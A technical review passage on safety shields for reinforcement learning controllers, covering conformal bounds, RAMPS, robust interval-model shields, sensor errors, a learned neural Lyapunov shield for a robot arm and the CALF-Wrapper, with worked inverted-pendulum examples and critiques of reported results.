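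The same argument underlies conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out errors into bounds. It requires the held-out errors and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A learning controller breaks this requirement. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the problem as circular, because a new policy changes the data the controller meets, and updating the held-out data changes the policy. On the pendulum, the error of a linear model fitted near upright grows roughly with the cube of the angle. It is about 37 times as large at 0.5 rad as at 0.15 rad, so held-out data from small angles would make ε far too low for a policy that explores larger ones.

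Ambadkar and colleagues refit the model and recalculate ε during training. In a two-page version, *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (2026), they claim that this progressively reduces the mismatch, which is weaker than a bound that holds throughout. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) combines a conformal bound with a limit on how fast the cost can change between states, and doesn't need to learn a barrier function.

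### RAMPS in simulation

The table gives the average number of safety violations during training. The second column shows the best of three constrained methods on each task, and the others show RAMPS with two kinds of model and two learning algorithms.

| Task | Best constrained method | Linear model, PPO | Koopman model, PPO | Koopman model, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 69 | 53 | 25 |
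| SafeHopper | 620 | 193 | 172 | 49 |
| SafeCheetah | 122 | 7 | 26 | 21 |
| SafeAnt | 1,221 | 162 | 111 | 242 |
| SafeHumanoid | 172 | 137 | 154 | 11 |

RAMPS reduced violations on every task, but on the humanoid the improvement depends on the learning algorithm. With PPO, the difference from the best constrained method is well within the spread between runs. On SafeHopper, RAMPS had 172 violations, while SPICE, an earlier shield, had 459 with the same kind of Koopman model, so the better result there comes from the shield and not only from the model. Removing the margin Eⱼ led to continuous violations.

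The humanoid has 348 state variables, far more than the examples with verified backups. A RAMPS check takes less than half a millisecond on average on the tasks with published timings. However, every version of RAMPS had some violations. On Pendulum and SafeHumanoid the shield found a plan at every step, so the theorem implies that the violations there came from model errors larger than ε or from steps before the shield was active.

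### Finite models with uncertain probabilities

For a plant with finitely many states and actions, the designer can put an interval around each transition probability. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which tracks a budget for the probability of a violation, assumes the worst values within these intervals. If 1,000 trials of an action never led to a collision, a shield based on observed frequencies would set the action's collision probability to zero. But if the model has 10,000 transitions and all the intervals must hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, the collision probability could still be as high as 1.3 per cent. A robust shield with a budget of 1 per cent might therefore block the action until more data narrow the interval.

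The budget still limits the probability of a violation, but this guarantee holds only with the chosen confidence over the sampled data. It requires a finite description of the safety-relevant dynamics and samples of every action in every state, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take from a simulator. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for any possible transition. Otherwise no amount of data could rule out a rare transition. Dividing the pendulum's angles and speeds into a grid is not enough to provide the finite description, since two states in the same cell can move to different cells.

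In tests on three kinds of environment, the robust shields met their safety thresholds, while the shield based on observed frequencies often missed them with small or moderate samples. No robust shield existed for one of the environments when there was too little data. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the theorem is better evidence for safety than the measured rates.

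### When the measured state is wrong

Even with a perfect model, the shield's prediction will be wrong if it starts from the wrong state. Goodall allows for random sensor noise by starting the rollout from an ellipsoid around the measurement instead of a point. This assumes that the noise is normal with zero mean and known variance. Normal noise is unbounded, so the assumption strictly conflicts with the backup's guarantee, which has to hold for every possible noise sequence. A constant offset is more dangerous because it doesn't average out. If the angle sensor reads 0.085 rad too low, the LQR brings the pendulum to rest at 0.157 rad, beyond the limit, while the monitor receives a reading of 0.072 rad. A known delay is easier to handle because the monitor can predict the current state from the old measurement, the model and the recorded torques.

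Comparing each prediction with the next measurement would expose the offset. At the false reading of 0.072 rad, the model predicts that the LQR's torque will produce an inward speed of 0.064 rad/s by the next update, but the measured speed stays at zero. An attacker who tampers with the sensors can defeat this check by sending readings that agree with the model. If the readings always show a motionless, upright pendulum, the LQR commands no torque and the model predicts no motion, which matches the readings. The real pendulum, starting from a lean of 0.001 rad, passes 0.15 rad after about 1.5 seconds. Only a second sensor that the attacker does not control could reveal the difference.

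## Learned certificates: a neural Lyapunov shield and a critic-based wrapper

The shields in the previous section learn how the plant moves, but a designer still supplies the condition they check. Two designs from 2026 learn this condition too. Cirrincione and Fagiolini train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function V of a robot arm, instead of deriving V from the Riccati equation. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) base the condition on a critic, the network that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning.

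The first proof requires the learned function V to satisfy an inequality at every state in a continuous region, while the second requires the learned critic to have an upper bound, which a designer can impose by clipping its output.

### A Lyapunov function from a neural network

The arm already has a model-based controller, the Slotine–Li adaptive controller, which tracks a moving target while it estimates unknown quantities such as masses. A policy trained with SAC adds a correction of at most 10 N m to each joint's torque. A second network estimates forces that the arm's equations leave out, and a third computes a lower-triangular matrix L(x) for

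V(x) = x'(L(x)L(x)' + εI)x

Here x contains the joint angles, velocities and tracking errors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 0.001. Since x'LL'x is the squared length of L'x, it is never negative. V is therefore positive everywhere except at x = 0, whatever the network's weights. Training has to provide the other property of a Lyapunov function, that V falls:

dV/dt + αV ≤ 0, with α > 0

Positive functions that fail this condition are easy to find. On the pendulum, V = θ² + ω² is positive away from upright, and its rate of change is 32θω + 6ωu. When the pendulum is at rest at 0.1 rad, this rate is zero for every torque u, so no torque satisfies the condition.

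### Training V and the policy together

Training starts by fitting V to a hand-derived Lyapunov function for the Slotine–Li controller. It then updates the policy, V and a penalty weight together, with the policy changing fastest and the weight slowest. The penalty at each state is

max(0, dV/dt + αV)

which is zero wherever V falls fast enough. The policy trains by the Lagrangian method with this penalty as its cost, and V's own training reduces the same penalty. Half of the penalty in V's training comes from states in past runs, a third from random states, and a sixth from states where a search found large violations.

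Training can reduce the penalty by adjusting the policy network to choose torques that make V fall, or by adjusting the V network until V falls along the current policy's motion. The limit on the average penalty is 1.5 times the 75th percentile of the violations under the Slotine–Li controller alone, so training can meet its target while V still rises in some states.

### The correction at run time

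The rate of change of V depends linearly on the torque: dV/dt = a + b'u, where a is the rate with no torque and b measures how strongly each joint's torque affects V. The condition is therefore b'u ≤ c, with c = −a − αV. If the policy's torque u breaks it, the shield applies the closest torque that satisfies it:

u* = u − max(0, b'u − c) b/|b|²

The formula needs no optimiser. In the earlier pendulum example, the rod leans by 0.14 rad and tips outward at 0.15 rad/s, and the policy proposes a torque of +1 N m. With the Riccati V and α = 1, the formula changes the torque to −1.05 N m, whereas the LQR would apply −1.96 N m.

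The formula doesn't account for the motor's torque limit, which is a serious problem where b is small. With V = θ² + ω² again, α = 1 and the pendulum at 0.1 rad, the condition requires a torque of −17 N m if the rod is moving outward at 0.0001 rad/s, and +16 N m if it is moving inward at the same speed. A tiny error in the measured speed can therefore reverse a very large command.

### What the proofs require of V

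Where b is zero, torque has no immediate effect on V, so V must fall fast enough without it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that, with no limit on torque, every state has a torque that satisfies the condition if and only if V falls fast enough in this way wherever b is zero. A better network can't remove these states, because for n joints b = 0 is n equations in more than n state variables, so its solutions generally form a surface.

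On the pendulum, the states where torque has no effect on V's rate of change form a line. For the Riccati V, this line is ω = −3.79θ, where the LQR commands no torque. V falls there at 7.6 times its value per second with the motor off, so the test passes for any α up to 7.6. For V = θ² + ω², the line is ω = 0, and the test fails there for every positive α.

If V passes and the model is exact, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) while the arm stays in the region where the conditions hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the arm stays there. With the published constants, V lies between 0.001|x|² and about 100|x|², so |x| could grow about 316-fold while V falls. To guarantee that |x| never exceeds 3, the radius used to estimate the constants, the arm would have to start with |x| below 0.0095. These constants are conservative, but there is no tighter argument to replace them.

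The theorem also conflicts with tracking a moving target. V includes the joint angles as well as the tracking errors, so it can approach zero only if the arm and its target both come to rest at zero angle. In the experiments the target follows a sine wave, so V can't keep shrinking forever and the decrease condition must eventually fail. Leaving the joint angles out of the quadratic form would avoid this conflict.

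When the model is inexact, the shield tightens the condition by L_Vδ, where L_V is the steepest slope of V and δ is the largest error in the predicted motion without torque. Training measures the average error, which can be much smaller than the largest. The proof also assumes that the effect of torque is known exactly. A payload changes the arm's inertia and therefore the effect of torque, so this assumption fails unless the shield receives the payload as an input.

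### Verifying V between samples

Training evaluates V at a finite number of states, so ruling out violations between them requires a separate argument. Cirrincione and Fagiolini bound the largest violation in the region by the average violation over N random samples plus a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. In the limit, this would mean that the largest violation can't exceed the average, which is false whenever the violation varies between states.

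A sound version would take the largest sampled violation and add the most the violation could grow between samples. That requires closely spaced samples in every direction. Ten values per variable give 100 sample states for the pendulum, 10¹⁰ for the ten-variable state of a two-joint arm, and 10³⁵ for the seven-joint arm in the same study. Cirrincione and Fagiolini concede that their bound is vacuous above ten dimensions.

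Other methods check whole regions. Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe earlier work by Chang and colleagues that pairs a neural V with a falsifier, a program that looks for counterexamples and can establish that none exist. The search for violations during the arm's training can find counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. Malaniya and colleagues point to α,β-CROWN, a verification tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs. It propagates bounds through the network and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Applying such a tool to V would also require bounds on V's slope and on the arm's dynamics. Cirrincione and Fagiolini leave a verified region of attraction as an open problem.

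### The two-joint arm

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with two 1 kg links carried a payload of up to 1.5 kg. Training stopped at episode 76 with a numerical error, and the evaluation used the best checkpoint, from episode 49. The table gives the average tracking error in radians over five random seeds.

| Payload (kg) | Slotine–Li, normal friction | Learned shield, normal friction | Slotine–Li, fivefold friction | Learned shield, fivefold friction |
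|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The learned system roughly halved the error at 0.4 kg, but it was worse than the Slotine–Li controller in 13 of the 16 conditions. Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe 0.4 kg as the centre of the training distribution, although the five payload levels used in training average 0.74 kg. In the text, they also report a 32 per cent improvement at 0.2 kg with fivefold friction, but in their table the error more than doubles.

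With the shield on, no payload and normal friction, the error was 22 rad, or three and a half turns. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this error to dividing by a very small |b|². Switching the shield off when |b|² is small reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, so the policy probably contributed too.

A separate test at 0.4 kg compared versions of the design:

| Version | Error, normal friction | Error, fivefold friction |
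|---|---|---|
| Slotine–Li alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With the policy, no shield | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With the policy and learned V | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.452 |

A shield with the hand-derived V did no better than the policy alone, so the gain comes from the learned V. The learned shield's corrections seem to act as a second tracking controller. But the best version has no margin for model error, so the theorem applies to it only if the model is exact. Adding the margin made tracking worse than with no learning. With the estimated L_V of 600, that margin would cover a δ of only 0.0008.

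### A shield that acts on 70 per cent of steps

Cirrincione and Fagiolini also simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm. Here the baseline controller had the exact model. After 40 episodes of training from scratch, the learned system's tracking error was 0.165 rad, compared with 0.162 rad for the baseline alone, and the shield corrected 36 per cent of steps.

In runs that resumed from an earlier checkpoint, by contrast, the shield corrected about 70 per cent of steps, and the error was around 0.18 rad. Nine changes to the reward or the test conditions made little difference. The proposed explanation is that V adapts to whichever policy produces its training data, and the shield then corrects departures from that policy. The recommended remedy is to retrain V from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

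A companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), attributes the 70 per cent to training that put the policy and the shield in conflict. Its policy takes a short history of the arm's motion as input and outputs gains for the tracking controller instead of a torque. If the torque depends linearly on these gains, the decrease condition becomes a linear inequality in them, and the permitted gains form a box with the part on one side of a plane removed. Training penalises the distance from this set, and a run-time projection moves any gains still outside it into the set.

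Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the shield never activates at the optimum of the constrained problem. This follows almost directly from the problem's definition, which requires the policy's output to be permitted at all times, and the same would be true of a policy that chose torques. For training that stops short of the optimum, they claim that the activation rate is at most a constant times the average distance from the permitted set. That can't hold in general, because a policy that misses the set very slightly on every step has an activation rate of 100 per cent and an average distance near zero. The reformulation encourages the policy to stay in the set, but it doesn't predict how often the shield will act.

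### The critic as a reference

Malaniya and colleagues instead require the plant to reach a goal set, such as a small range of angles around upright, and stay there. They assume a fallback controller that achieves this, perhaps slowly, and a base policy that gets more reward but may never reach the goal. Their CALF-Wrapper (CALF stands for "critic as a Lyapunov function") switches between the two.

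An earlier method, CALF, solves a constrained optimisation problem at every step and keeps learning while it runs. The wrapper takes a trained policy and its critic and leaves both unchanged. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state, and at each step works as follows:

1. If the state is in the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, the wrapper evaluates the critic. If the result exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the base policy acts and the result becomes the new reference.
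3. If it doesn't, the wrapper draws a random number, and the base policy acts with probability ρ. The reference stays the same.
4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

Suppose the reference is −100 and ν is 0.5. A critic value of −99.7 improves on the reference by only 0.3, so the fallback acts unless the random draw selects the base policy. A value of −99.2 lets the base policy act and becomes the new reference, so the critic value must then reach at least −98.7 to pass the test again.

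The random acceptances sometimes let the base policy act when the critic's estimate dips briefly. Their probability decays as ρ = pλᵗ, with λ below 1, so their expected number over an infinite run is at most p/(1 − λ).

### How the wrapper inherits the fallback's property

With probability 1, the base policy acts only a finite number of times. Each acceptance by the critic raises the reference by at least ν, and the reference can't exceed the critic's upper limit, so these acceptances must stop. The random acceptances also stop, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the last acceptance, only the fallback acts. If the fallback converges to the goal set from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, the wrapped system does too.

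The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate. If a task's rewards are never positive, the designer can clip the critic at zero, since no true value is higher. The proof's assumption that the fallback works from every state is harder to meet. The pendulum's LQR doesn't meet it, because a 2 N m motor can't hold the rod at rest beyond 23.6°. A suitable fallback would have to swing the rod up from any position before balancing it.

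"Eventually" can mean long after an episode ends. In the pendulum experiment, the threshold was ν = 0.0155 and an episode lasted 200 steps. If the critic starts at −100 and has an upper limit of zero, the wrapper can accept the base policy up to about 6,450 times.

A second theorem gives probabilities for finite times. It assumes that the critic is continuous, that the states with critic values at least as high as the lowest near the goal form a bounded set, and that random acceptance is off wherever the critic is below its starting value. The fallback must also bring the expected distance from the goal below a known bound β(D, m) after m steps from distance D, with β shrinking to zero. Then

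P(within distance r of the goal by step H) ≥ p(t) − Cβ(D, m)/r, with H = (N + t + 1)m

Here N is the largest possible number of acceptances by the critic, p(t) is a lower bound on the probability of no random acceptance from step t onwards, and D bounds the distance at the start and after any base action. C is 1 + N plus the sum of the random acceptance probabilities. If no random acceptance occurs from step t onwards, the base policy acts at most N + t times in the first H steps, so the fallback must act at least m times in a row at some point. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that such a stretch fails to bring the plant within r.

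Suppose the fallback reduces the expected distance by 5 per cent per step, r is a tenth of D, N is 6,450 and λ is 0.95 with p = 1. For a probability of 98 per cent, the formula gives an H of about two million steps, or 28 hours at the pendulum's update rate. The actual time would probably be far shorter, because the bound allows for the worst arrangement of base actions. A similar bound applies to staying near the goal if the fallback always acts there and the sum of β over all future steps is finite.

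### Reaching the goal and staying safe

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of constraints on states or actions. If the base policy pushes the pendulum over, as in the counterexample to the angle test, and a fallback then swings the rod back up and balances it, the wrapper's theorem still holds. But the rod has exceeded the angle limit, and the recovery doesn't undo any harm done before it.

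One of the theorem's bounds states that the probability of the plant straying more than a distance R from the goal within T steps is at most (T + 1)Δ/R. Here Δ is an upper bound on the expected distance at each step, and it is at least the radius of the permitted starting region. To guarantee a probability of at most 1 per cent over 200 steps, R has to be 20,100 times Δ, which is too large to be a useful safety limit.

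### Four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on the pendulum, a cart-pole that starts with the pole down, an underwater vehicle that has to reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone, and a mobile robot that can collect a treasure on its way to a goal. They used PPO for the first two and TD3, another standard algorithm, for the others. For comparison, they trained Lagrangian versions of both algorithms that penalized failure to reach the goal.

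They ran the wrapper in six modes with different amounts of random acceptance. In Guarded, the mode they recommend, random acceptances are expected to take up a tenth of the episode, not counting steps inside the goal set. For well-trained policies, the table gives the average return and the share of 100 runs that ended in the goal set.

| Task | Fallback | Base policy | Guarded wrapper | Lagrangian training |
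|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% | −274, 100% |
| Cart-pole | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% | −557, 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% | −577, 100% |

On the treasure task, the Guarded wrapper had a return of 33, compared with −30 for the fallback alone. It reached the goal in every run, while Lagrangian training reached it in 99 per cent of runs. The wrapper can outperform both of its parts because the base policy does well early in a run and the fallback finishes the task.

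With policies from early in training, Guarded reached the goal in every run, while the Lagrangian policies did so in 0, 97, 1 and 79 per cent of runs on the four tasks. This comparison mostly measures the fallback, which reaches the goal every time by itself. Return is a better test of what the wrapper adds. Across all tasks and modes, the wrapper's return was significantly higher than the fallback's in 23 of 24 comparisons with well-trained policies. With poorly trained policies, it was significantly higher in only one of 24 and significantly lower in 15.

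The underwater vehicle had the largest loss. With a poor policy and critic, its return under Guarded was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. Every run still counted as a success. Time in the contaminated zone lowers the return but doesn't affect the success rate.

With more random acceptance, a robot could still succeed eventually, but often not in time. In the mode called High, a well-trained treasure robot earned a return of 34 but ended in the goal set in only 6 per cent of runs. After 1,000 steps, the random acceptance probability was still 47 per cent.

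### Critic noise and computing time

Malaniya and colleagues tested the effect of critic errors by adding random noise to the critic's output in the mode without random acceptance. Every run reached the goal, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 200ν. At that noise level, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost the same as the fallback's.

This kind of noise tends to favour the fallback, because one unusually high value raises the reference and later values rarely exceed it. The noise was also smaller than the factor of 200 suggests, since 200ν is only 3.1 on the pendulum, where the return was −215. A critic that consistently assigns too high a value to the base policy's mistakes is a harder test, and the early checkpoints come closer to it. Without any random acceptance, the poorly trained critic still reduced the underwater vehicle's return to −1,148.

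The wrapper took at most 0.27 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, about 0.5% of the pendulum's update interval. In some PPO settings, the wrapper was slightly faster than running the base policy alone, because it skips the policy network when the fallback acts.

### Prior knowledge and the cost of an error

The Lyapunov shield needs a baseline controller, knowledge of how torque affects the arm, a bound on the remaining model error, and an operating region in which V passes its test. The wrapper needs the goal set and a fallback that reaches it from everywhere. The wrapper uses no model at run time, but proving that the fallback works usually requires one.

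If the shield's V is badly shaped, there may be no torque that passes the shield's test, or the motor may be unable to supply one that does, as seems to have happened with the arm carrying no payload. An error in the wrapper's critic lowers the reward and delays arrival at the goal, but doesn't prevent it. The error can also let the base policy do damage on the way.

On the pendulum, a Simplex layer with the ellipse V ≤ 0.463 could prevent that damage, using the LQR as both backup and fallback. In the linear model, the LQR brings the pendulum upright from every state in this ellipse, so the wrapper's argument still holds if the ellipse is treated as the whole state space. The pendulum would then be in the ellipse at every update and eventually come to rest upright. However, the design would again need an accurate model of the plant.
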